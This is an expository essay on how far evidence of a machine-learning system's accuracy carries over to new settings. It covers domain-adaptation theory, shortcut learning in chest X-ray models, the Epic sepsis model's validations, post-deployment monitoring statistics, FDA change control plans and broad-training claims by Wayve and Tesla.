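Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask what anyone can conclude about a classifier's error in a new setting from labelled cases in the old setting and unlabelled cases in the new one. Leaving out an allowance for the finite size of the samples, their answer is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

where h is the classifier, S is the source setting that supplied the training data, and T is the target setting where people want to use it.

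The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the classifier's error in the source setting, which engineers can estimate with an ordinary test.

The second term, half of d, measures how much the two settings differ in ways that matter to this type of classifier. Any two classifiers that the training method could have produced disagree on some share of the source cases and some share of the target cases. The term is the largest gap between those two shares across all such pairs. If two candidates disagree on 1 per cent of clear images and on 30 per cent of snowy ones, the term is at least 0.29. Measuring it takes no labels, because one can count disagreements without knowing which classifier is right. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence by training another classifier to tell source cases from target cases, and they treat a higher success rate as a sign that the settings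 are further apart.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single available classifier can achieve. It is small when some classifier works well in both settings and large when none does, perhaps because people in the two settings disagree about which emails are spam. Another theorem in the same paper has a separate term for this kind of disagreement, which Tian (2024) calls "posterior drift" in *Lecture 2*, a set of slides from Columbia University.

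This bound can be finite even for snow that never occurs in training, where importance weights do not exist. Unseen cases increase the divergence only if the candidate classifiers disagree more about them than about familiar ones. But the bound depends on λ, which nobody can calculate without labels from the new setting. Suppose the source error is 3.8 per cent and half the divergence is 5 per cent. If λ is 1 per cent, the target error is at most 9.8 per cent. If λ is 40 per cent, it is at most 48.8 per cent. The labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases could be the same in both situations. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, engineers with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere.

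They tested the theory on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, using classifiers that labelled each review positive or negative. They could treat λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a saucepan. As the theory predicts, classifiers made more mistakes on clothing reviews when their training reviews came from a more distant kind of product. But for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, and even an error bound of one half is worthless for a two-way classifier. The theory helped to rank sources of training data, but it didn't provide an error rate usable in a safety case.

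### Equal scores from different rules

A classifier can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe a system that relied heavily on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that occurs with the right answer in its training data but has no lasting connection to it.

An ordinary test cannot expose a shortcut that also works on the test set. If 95 per cent of the bear photographs contain snow and 95 per cent of the dog photographs do not, a model that recognises the animals' shapes with 95 per cent accuracy will get the same score as a model that checks only for snow. On photographs of equal numbers of bears and dogs in summer, the first model may still be right 95 per cent of the time, but the second will call every animal a dog and be right half the time.

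The training data and the test score therefore do not determine which rule the model has learned, a problem known as underspecification. Miller and colleagues found an extreme case in Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals. Models must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. Many models reached 95 per cent accuracy on images from the hospitals in the training data. On images from a hospital not in the training data, the same models' accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to 95 per cent.

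Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some models evidently depended on those details more than others. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. Training on artificially altered copies of the images reduced it but did not remove it. A hospital that chose among these models by their test scores could not have known whether it was buying a good detector or one that did no better than chance.

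Engineers can look for shortcuts directly. The National Academies suggest changing the backgrounds of test images to see whether the answers change, and examining which parts of an image influenced the result. These checks work best when someone already suspects the shortcut. An engineer who suspects that a system uses snow to recognize bears can test it on a picture of a bear pasted onto a beach, but a shortcut based on a faint trace left by a scanner is much harder to think of.

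### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural networks for reading X-rays worked outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had checked this. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They used the Indiana images only for testing, and no patient's X-rays appeared in both the training and test sets.

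They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at the other large hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
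| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | (in training data) | 0.815 |

All five results from unfamiliar hospitals were lower than the matching results from familiar ones. Three of the drops were statistically significant. The other two, in Indiana for the two networks trained on a single hospital's data, were not significant, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real decline there.

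The combined network scored 0.931 on the mixed test, much higher than the other two networks, but only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone. Within either hospital, it was hardly any better than the single-hospital networks at picking out the sick patients. Most of its advantage probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so a program could score well on the mixed test just by ranking Mount Sinai patients higher. A rule that did only this, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861.

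A separate neural network correctly identified the source hospital of 99.95 per cent of NIH test images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

Zech and colleagues tested whether a difference in disease rates encouraged the shortcut by building five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set drew half its patients from each hospital and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. In one set, the two hospitals had equal rates. A network trained on it scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. In another set, 9.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1 per cent of the NIH patients had pneumonia. A network trained on that set scored 0.899 on patients from the two hospitals and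 0.641 on patients in Indiana. This experiment is better evidence for a shortcut than the comparison between hospitals, because the researchers deliberately varied the disease rates at each hospital while keeping the overall rate constant.

Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no mistakes on more than 6,000 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and 41.1 per cent of the ward patients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8 per cent of the emergency patients. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference in machines only when they later went through the images by hand.

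The study has limits. Part of the gap in disease rates was a concept shift rather than a label shift, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, and the other sources were stricter. The combined network also had the highest score of the three in Indiana, 0.815, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Training on data from two hospitals may therefore have helped, though by less than the test at familiar hospitals suggested.

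*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop within one institution. A network trained to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays from the University of Chicago had an AUC of 0.76 on test patients from the original dataset of 9,860 people, and 0.67 on a second dataset of 5,893 people from the university. The second dataset ran for almost a year longer, so change over time may be one cause, but the collection periods overlapped. To check whether chance had played a part, the researchers divided the first dataset into training and test patients in 200 different ways.

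### When accuracy carries over

Miller and colleagues found that a test score is nevertheless often a very good guide to performance elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on familiar images and on images from a shifted distribution. They plotted one accuracy against the other, stretching both scales to make differences near 0 and 100 per cent easier to see. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

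The usual measure of such a fit is R², which is 1 when the line accounts for all the variation. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained to classify small photographs and then tested on a new set of photographs in the same categories. It was 0.984 for 162 models trained on satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and then tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Changing a model's size, settings or training time moved it along the line but hardly ever off it.

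The models still lost accuracy in the new setting, but by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. In it, two classes of cases form two overlapping clouds of points, and the shift moves the clouds and changes their spread. The accuracies then satisfy, approximately,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, α is the factor by which the shift scales the distance between the clouds, and γ is the factor by which it scales their spread. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90 per cent accuracy at home has about 82 per cent in the new setting, and a model with 95 per cent has about 87 per cent. The better model stays better.

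The formula holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the models' particular weaknesses, so an adversary who knew the models could choose a shift that broke the pattern. The structure of the data also matters. R² fell to 0.44 when the researchers added random noise of equal strength in every direction to the small photographs, but it was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the photographs.

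These findings weaken the strict statistical view. For many kinds of shift, a buyer who can't test in the new setting should still prefer the model that scored best in the old one. But a ranking isn't enough to tell whether the best model is good enough. The buyer also needs to know where the line runs, which normally means measuring the accuracy of several models on labelled data from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares the line for accuracy with a similar line for how often pairs of models agree. Agreement can be counted without labels, so it could help to predict accuracy where the correlation is strong.

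The correlation does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found several exceptions, including Camelyon17. Photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations were a partial exception, because R² was 0.881 for models first trained on a large general collection of images but only 0.536 for other models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can even be negative, so that models with better test scores do worse in the new setting. Noisy data can cause this when the inputs also contain many features irrelevant to the right answer. Shortcuts make it more likely, because models tend to rely on them over the more complicated features that matter.

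X-rays fit that description well, because their labels were extracted by software from written reports and the images are full of traces of the hospital. Across the five artificial datasets that Zech and colleagues built, the AUC at the familiar hospitals rose from 0.739 through 0.807, 0.849 and 0.860 to 0.899, while the AUC in Indiana fell from 0.732 through 0.703, 0.683 and 0.650 to 0.641. This exact reversal is only suggestive, because the Indiana figures are imprecise and each network had its own test set at the familiar hospitals. Still, choosing the network with the best score at those hospitals would have meant choosing the one that did worst in Indiana.

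A reasonable reading is that test scores carry over when the new setting makes the task harder for every model in much the same way, but not when it removes a shortcut that some models depend on. It is hard to know in advance which case applies. A hospital has more reason to worry than a company that sorts holiday photographs, because every scanner leaves its own traces in the images, and a model can use these as a shortcut.

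### Testing in the new setting

Taken literally, the statistical view would rule out almost every useful system, because the cases a system handles in use never have exactly the same distribution as its training data. Its more practical advocates can ask only for a test on labelled cases from the place where the system will be used. Such a test needs no theory of the shift or estimate of λ, and it would expose a shortcut that had stopped working.

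Measuring an error rate is also practical for common events. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent cases are enough to measure it to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Rare events require far more data. To measure with the same precision how often a detector misses pneumonia, a hospital would need 738 X-rays from patients who had it. At Indiana's rate of about 1 per cent, it would have to collect and label more than 70,000 X-rays, about 19 times as many as the Indiana dataset contained. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and other methods need fewer cases, but rare events remain difficult to measure, and the important events for a shuttle, such as hitting a pedestrian, are far rarer than pneumonia.

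The National Academies propose that engineers divide the operating domain into scenarios, set a target for each, and collect enough data to meet every target, rather than draw training and test data from a single distribution and report one average. The committee found that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. A car company that followed this approach would report error rates of 2 per cent in clear weather and 20 per cent in rain, so an average of 3.8 per cent would not mislead a buyer in a wet city. The approach still depends on someone listing the scenarios, and snow will have its own error rate only if that person includes it.

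## The view that trust must be renewed by evidence from use

A hospital that tests a detector on its own patients learns how well it worked on those patients in those months. Advocates of monitoring argue that this result starts to go out of date as soon as staff rely on the detector, because the mix of patients changes, laboratories buy new equipment, doctors adopt new guidelines, and manufacturers update their software. On this view, approval before release can justify trust at first, but continued trust requires fresh evidence from use.

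The best argument for renewing trust with evidence from use is that nobody has to foresee the cause of a failure. An engineer who writes an operational design domain has to think of fog before testing for it, and a statistician who reports an error rate for each scenario has to think of snow. Someone who counts a system's mistakes will see the count rise whatever the cause. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) review 100 academic works and 36 blogs, white papers and similar documents. They describe monitoring as an extension of testing, because testers cannot try every situation in advance.

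The UN rules for driverless vehicles already include a duty to monitor performance in service. Medicine is a good field for examining this idea, because hospitals can often check later from their records whether a prediction was right.

### How a system goes out of date

Engineers call distribution shift that develops over time "drift". *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide to AI for clinicians, lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment, patient demographics and clinical practice among the causes. Suppose a hospital's new blood analyser gives slightly higher readings than the old one. A program that uses those readings will give every patient a higher risk score and raise more alarms, although the patients are no sicker and the software is the same.

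A change in practice can be harder to spot. If doctors used to order a certain test only for patients who worried them, a model may have learned to treat the order as a warning sign. Once doctors order the test for everybody under a new guideline, the order no longer indicates higher risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also lists users' behaviour and the way a device fits into daily work as causes of changes in performance in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025). For example, a nurse who has answered forty false alarms may be slower to answer the next one.

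The COVID-19 pandemic changed patients, staffing and treatment together, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that models from before the pandemic performed unpredictably during it. Slower decline is harder to measure. The University of Chicago's COVID-19 network did worse on the dataset that ran later, but time may explain only part of the drop. According to the same guide for clinicians, nobody systematically re-evaluates most of the clinical AI tools now in use. A decline at most hospitals would therefore go unmeasured.

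### The Epic sepsis model, 2018 to 2026

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the electronic health records company Epic Systems released a model that scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic had developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

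Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic's fact sheet gives a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level studied, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67 per cent). Only about 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

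Drift is one possible cause of the gap, since the Michigan patients came three years or more after the training data. They also came from a different health system, and Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns little from an alert that follows the order. The study can't separate these causes. It does establish that hundreds of hospitals relied on a model whose published accuracy one large hospital system could not reproduce from its own records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of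 a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs from several such outside checks ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed some of the earlier criticisms and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, starting when staff at each one switched it on. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each.

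| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Evidence from use can justify restoring trust in a product as well as withdrawing it. The old version of Epic's product ran silently on the same patients and had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site, and Epic's own figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the researchers'.

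The evidence is also specific to the hospital it came from. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's alert score of 37 would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. Epic advises against using the model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan these were almost a third of all sepsis cases (last row), and the AUC of 0.82 does not measure how well the model performs on them.

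The study covered between two and 17 months at each site and reported one overall result for each, so it does not show whether the model was getting worse. Discouragingly, it also reports that more than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025, four years after the critical Michigan study.

### Watching inputs, outputs and outcomes

Suppose a hospital wants to monitor a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Before switching it on, staff record the software version, the alert threshold, the mix of patients and the error rate in a local test. These records give them a baseline for later comparisons.

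Staff can watch the inputs from the first day. A script can measure the brightness of each image and count the images from each scanner, the patients over 80 and the records with missing fields. If a new scanner starts to supply a third of the images, staff know within hours. They do not know whether the change affects the program's readings, because the program may read the new images well.

Outputs are just as quick to check. If the program has flagged 10 per cent of patients for months and suddenly flags 18 per cent, the cause might be a fault or a rise in influenza. A steady rate doesn't rule out a problem either, because the program could be missing more real cases while raising more false alarms.

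Engineers can measure the error rate directly only by comparing predictions with outcomes, which arrive late. A second radiologist may need days to review an image. If a program predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days, nobody can score a prediction of survival until the 30 days are over. Naveed and colleagues report that true labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers monitor shifts in inputs and outputs instead.

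Labels can also be missing because of what the program predicted. If doctors order a CT scan only for patients the program flags, the hospital will learn about its false alarms but seldom about the cases it missed. Staff can correct for this by sending a random sample of unflagged patients' X-rays to a radiologist. The Epic researchers had a related difficulty because their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised counted as not having it.

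Finally, someone has to respond when the numbers change. It helps to decide in advance which changes will trigger an investigation and who may switch the program off, because people can usually find an innocent explanation at the time.

### When an alert changes the outcome

A good medical alert leads a doctor to act, which may prevent the predicted event and make the prediction look like a mistake. In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) find that the more harm a program prevents, the worse its measured performance becomes.

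Suppose a program monitors 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. The program is therefore right about 40 per cent of the patients it flags, and it catches 80 per cent of those in danger (40 of 50). If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 from deteriorating, the records will show only 20 flagged and 10 unflagged patients deteriorating. The program will then appear to be right about 20 per cent of the patients it flags and to catch 67 per cent of those in danger (20 of 30). An administrator who sees only these figures might switch off the program, even though its alerts helped doctors protect 20 patients.

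Ansari and colleagues propose a correction. For the share of flagged patients who were truly in danger, it is

true share = observed share − (effect of the program ÷ share of patients flagged)

The program's effect is the change it causes in the overall rate of deterioration. In the example, the rate falls from 5 to 3 per cent, so the effect is −0.02. The program flags 10 per cent of patients, so the corrected share is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, which matches the true share. In simulations, alerts that raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points made the observed share about 65 per cent too low, and the correction brought it close to the true value.

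The effect is hard to measure because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patients without the program. Analysts must therefore use records of who received the treatment to estimate how much it helps. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, and if the records don't capture everything that influenced the doctors' choice, the estimate will be wrong in a way that no test can detect. The method also covers only programs that make a single yes-or-no prediction for each patient, so it can't be used for one that issues a new score every 15 minutes.

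Withholding the program's output for a few randomly chosen patients would give a clean comparison without these assumptions. But Ansari and colleagues point out that once doctors have come to depend on a program, withholding it may put those patients at risk.

The error can also run the other way, making an alert look more accurate than it is. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help to make the patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their 2026 results. They suggest the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new version arrived and the four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. A monitoring team should therefore work out how the alert could change the label before deciding whether the figures are likely to be too high or too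 low.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a system has handled 1,000 cases at one hospital without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, or three failures in 1,000 uses. For any large number n of uses without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so demonstrating a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free uses.

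The bound applies only to that hospital and that version of the software, while conditions stay the same. If ten hospitals each have 100 clean uses, the combined 1,000 uses limit only their average failure rate, and the bound for any one hospital from its own record is about 3 per cent. After an update, the old version's clean record gives some reason for confidence in a new version that differs slightly, but it no longer supports the figure of 0.3 per cent. A clean record also means little unless somebody checked the cases, because an unnoticed failure would be counted as a success.

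Detecting decline is a different task. Suppose a program's error rate has been 2 per cent and staff want to know if it rises to 4 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real rise. The standard formula for the number of labelled cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5 per cent chance and 0.842 to the 80 per cent chance. Among 390 cases, staff should expect about 8 mistakes at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and they would raise the alarm at 13. A hospital that labels 50 cases a week needs eight weeks to collect them.

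Staff who run this test six times a year have about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes. Testing more often, on overlapping sets of cases, raises the chance further unless they use a method made for repeated checks. One such method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far results differ from what staff expect and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. Ansari and colleagues cite simulations by Feng and colleagues in which one version of CUSUM became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more. This is probably because, as in the example of the 20 saved patients, doctors who act on more alerts alter more of the labels.

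### Approving future changes in advance

A manufacturer that discovers drift will usually want to retrain its model. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the FDA. This requirement could keep an outdated model in use while its replacement waits for review. A December 2022 law lets manufacturers avoid this delay by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, when they first apply for permission to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again.

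Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It specifies whether people or software will carry the change out, and whether every device will receive the same one or each hospital its own.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
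- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The pneumonia program's plan might permit yearly retraining on new X-rays and the addition of one more make of scanner. The protocol could require each new version to catch at least 90 per cent of pneumonia cases at hospitals that supplied no training data, and to do no worse than the version it replaces. The manufacturer would release only versions that pass. Extending the program from adults to children would normally need a new submission, because the FDA expects changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use and, in general, within the medical purposes and patients the agency has already authorised.

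The plan therefore combines two views of trust. Evidence from new data justifies each new version, but only inside a boundary that the manufacturer declared and the FDA examined at the start. The agency prefers a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider models that update automatically, and it suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. Changing the plan generally requires another submission.

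The August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the same three elements. It also covers what manufacturers must put on the label and when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised plans under all three of its main routes to market.

Change control plans cover updating a model more fully than detecting that it needs an update. The recommended protocol includes monitoring in real use only where applicable, and a manufacturer that never intends to change its model needs no plan at all, even though drift can still make that model worse. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review, cites a study by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9 per cent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for surveillance after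 release.

### The FDA and performance in use

In a 2025 request for comment, the FDA observed that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked manufacturers and hospitals what they measure once a device is in use, what prompts them to investigate further and how they respond when performance declines. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and the request proposed no rules.

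In January 2026 the FDA loosened its policy on software that supports doctors' decisions. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) predicts that more AI tools will reach users without FDA review as a result. It adds that then-commissioner Makary promised lighter regulation of AI while stressing monitoring after release.

In a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 on generative AI (systems that produce text or images), the FDA considers whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release and to rely more on monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). In its announcement of the paper, the FDA (2026) compares the proposed tests before release to the way doctors train and qualify. The tests would begin with benchmarks, followed by clinical confirmation.

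National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many of these devices run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often belongs to another company. If that company changes its model, the device may behave differently even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. The paper therefore raises the possibility of monitoring the foundation model as well as the device.

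The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, and *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes their advice as competing. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has still not finalised its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working lives, though it has made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. So far the FDA has more often asked about routine measurement of accuracy in use than required it. Relaxing the checks before release makes sense only if the later checks take place, and the 9 per cent figure gives little reason to assume that they will.

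### Harm before detection

Even good monitoring finds a problem only after it has begun. Suppose the pneumonia program reads 500 X-rays a week, of which radiologists label 50, and its error rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent. Staff need eight weeks of labelled cases to test for the rise. If each label takes four weeks to arrive, they can complete the test 12 weeks after the rise, by which time the program has made about 120 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate. The test will still miss the rise one time in five.

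Rarer failures take even longer to detect. Detecting a rise from one failure in 10,000 uses to two in 10,000, with the same chances of a false alarm and a missed rise, takes about 80,000 labelled cases. At 50 cases a week, that would take about 31 years, and the manufacturer will have replaced the software many times by then. A company can collect cases faster by combining data from many hospitals, as Epic could with the 731 that used its second sepsis model in August 2025. But the combined failure rate can stay level while the model's performance gets much worse at one hospital, and the differences between Michigan and Emory suggest this is a real danger.

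Advocates of monitoring reply that a manufacturer can limit the harm by releasing a system in stages. It might begin with a silent phase, in which the program makes predictions that nobody sees. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a review of AI for predicting sepsis after surgery, explains that such a phase can test accuracy, the supply of live data and the number of alerts before any output influences care. Because doctors cannot react to alerts they never receive, a silent phase also removes the labelling problem, but it cannot show how doctors will react once they see the alerts. The program might then go to one ward, then to one hospital, and later to several.

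The bound of 3/n gives a rough guide to how fast the stages can grow. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, another 1,000 uses would produce about three failures, and another 10,000 would produce about 30. A manufacturer can keep the expected number near three per stage by never more than doubling the total number of uses at once. Three failures may be tolerable if a doctor checks every result, but not if each one kills someone. In that case, the evidence has to come from tests that put no patient at risk.

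Stages work best for a new system or a new version. A manufacturer can send an update to a few hospitals while the rest keep the old version for comparison. Stages protect less against changes the manufacturer does not control. When a hospital replaces its blood analyser after the final stage, every patient's readings change on the same day, and the hospital may again need eight weeks of labelled cases to learn whether the program still works.

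## The view that broad training makes fixed limits less necessary

The three views so far all require someone to define a domain, label local test cases or wait for outcomes in each new setting. Advocates of broad training think much of this work makes up for a weakness of older systems, which learned from narrow data. They argue that few cases will be truly new to a model trained on enough varied examples, so a tight boundary will mostly stop people from using a system that would have worked.

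This view offers a way to avoid listing every condition that could matter to a vehicle. The engineers of the hospital shuttle never thought of a patient with a drip stand. Traffic data from many countries may not include one either, but it does include people pushing prams, bicycles and shopping trolleys, and a model trained on it may handle the patient in the same way. On this view, a case is new only if nothing in training helps with it, and more varied training leaves fewer such cases. The X-ray network trained on data from two hospitals scored best in Indiana, which is slight evidence for this view.

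Advocates also point to the work that narrow domains require. A company that relies on detailed maps has to make new ones for each city and keep them up to date. According to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, the software of Wayve, a British self-driving company, does not rely on high-definition maps or location-specific engineering.

### Driving in unfamiliar cities

Wayve trains a single neural network to drive and expects it to cope with new places much as a human driver does. The Cambridge Department of Engineering contrasts this approach with systems that depend on hand-coded rules or geofences (boundaries on a map that a vehicle may not cross). Virgin's *Wayve tests autonomous cars in new cities* describes an early trial in September 2021, in which a system trained in London drove more than 610 km in Cambridge, Coventry, Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester without being adapted to those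 cities.

The company's later trials were much larger. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days, across Europe, North America and Asia, without retraining. Wayve had no earlier data from about 13 of the cities (14 per cent) and only sparse data from partners for another 47 per cent. The routes included hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps, wet highways in Montana and narrow streets in Yokohama. By 2026 the company was claiming more than 500 cities.

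These figures cover cities and hours but not how often the people supervising the car had to take over. Wayve had logged about 10,000 hours of supervised driving. Even if none of those hours included a dangerous mistake, the 3/n rule would show only that such mistakes happen less often than about once every 3,300 hours, or nine years of driving at an hour a day. The hours also average only about 110 per city, and 110 hours without a dangerous mistake would show only that the rate in that city is below about one every 37 hours.

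Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's finding that its model approached its British level of performance in the United States after training on 500 hours of additional American data. That is very little data for a new country, and good evidence that most of what the model had learned carried over. It also implies that the model drove less well there before the additional training, so local data still helped.

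Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made a bolder claim in April 2025. Fortune reported that he told investors that once the company's robotaxis worked in a few American cities, "we can make it work anywhere in America". In January 2026 Tesla planned to be in seven metropolitan areas by the end of June. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, it had reached only three of them (Dallas, Houston and Miami) before it announced Tampa and Orlando the day before its July earnings call. The service in Houston and Miami covered only outlying parts of those cities. Electrek (2026) reported in April that Waymo, which has always expanded one area at a time, was already in 11 cities and ran all its robotaxis without human drivers.

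Tesla's slow expansion doesn't prove that its software fails in new cities. The company may have been short of vehicles or permits, or may have been cautious. Weather could also be a harder test than geography, and US regulators have investigated crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Still, both companies accept narrower limits when nobody is supervising. Wayve's test cars have driven in hundreds of cities, but its first product for private cars, due in 2027, will steer and navigate under the driver's supervision. Broad training seems to let a system drive reasonably well in most places, which is a lower standard than driving there without supervision.

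### Tasks that nobody trained for

Language models offer the better case for broad training. Developers train them on enormous collections of text, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. People use the same model to write software, plan meals and summarise contracts, though nobody designed it specifically for any of these jobs.

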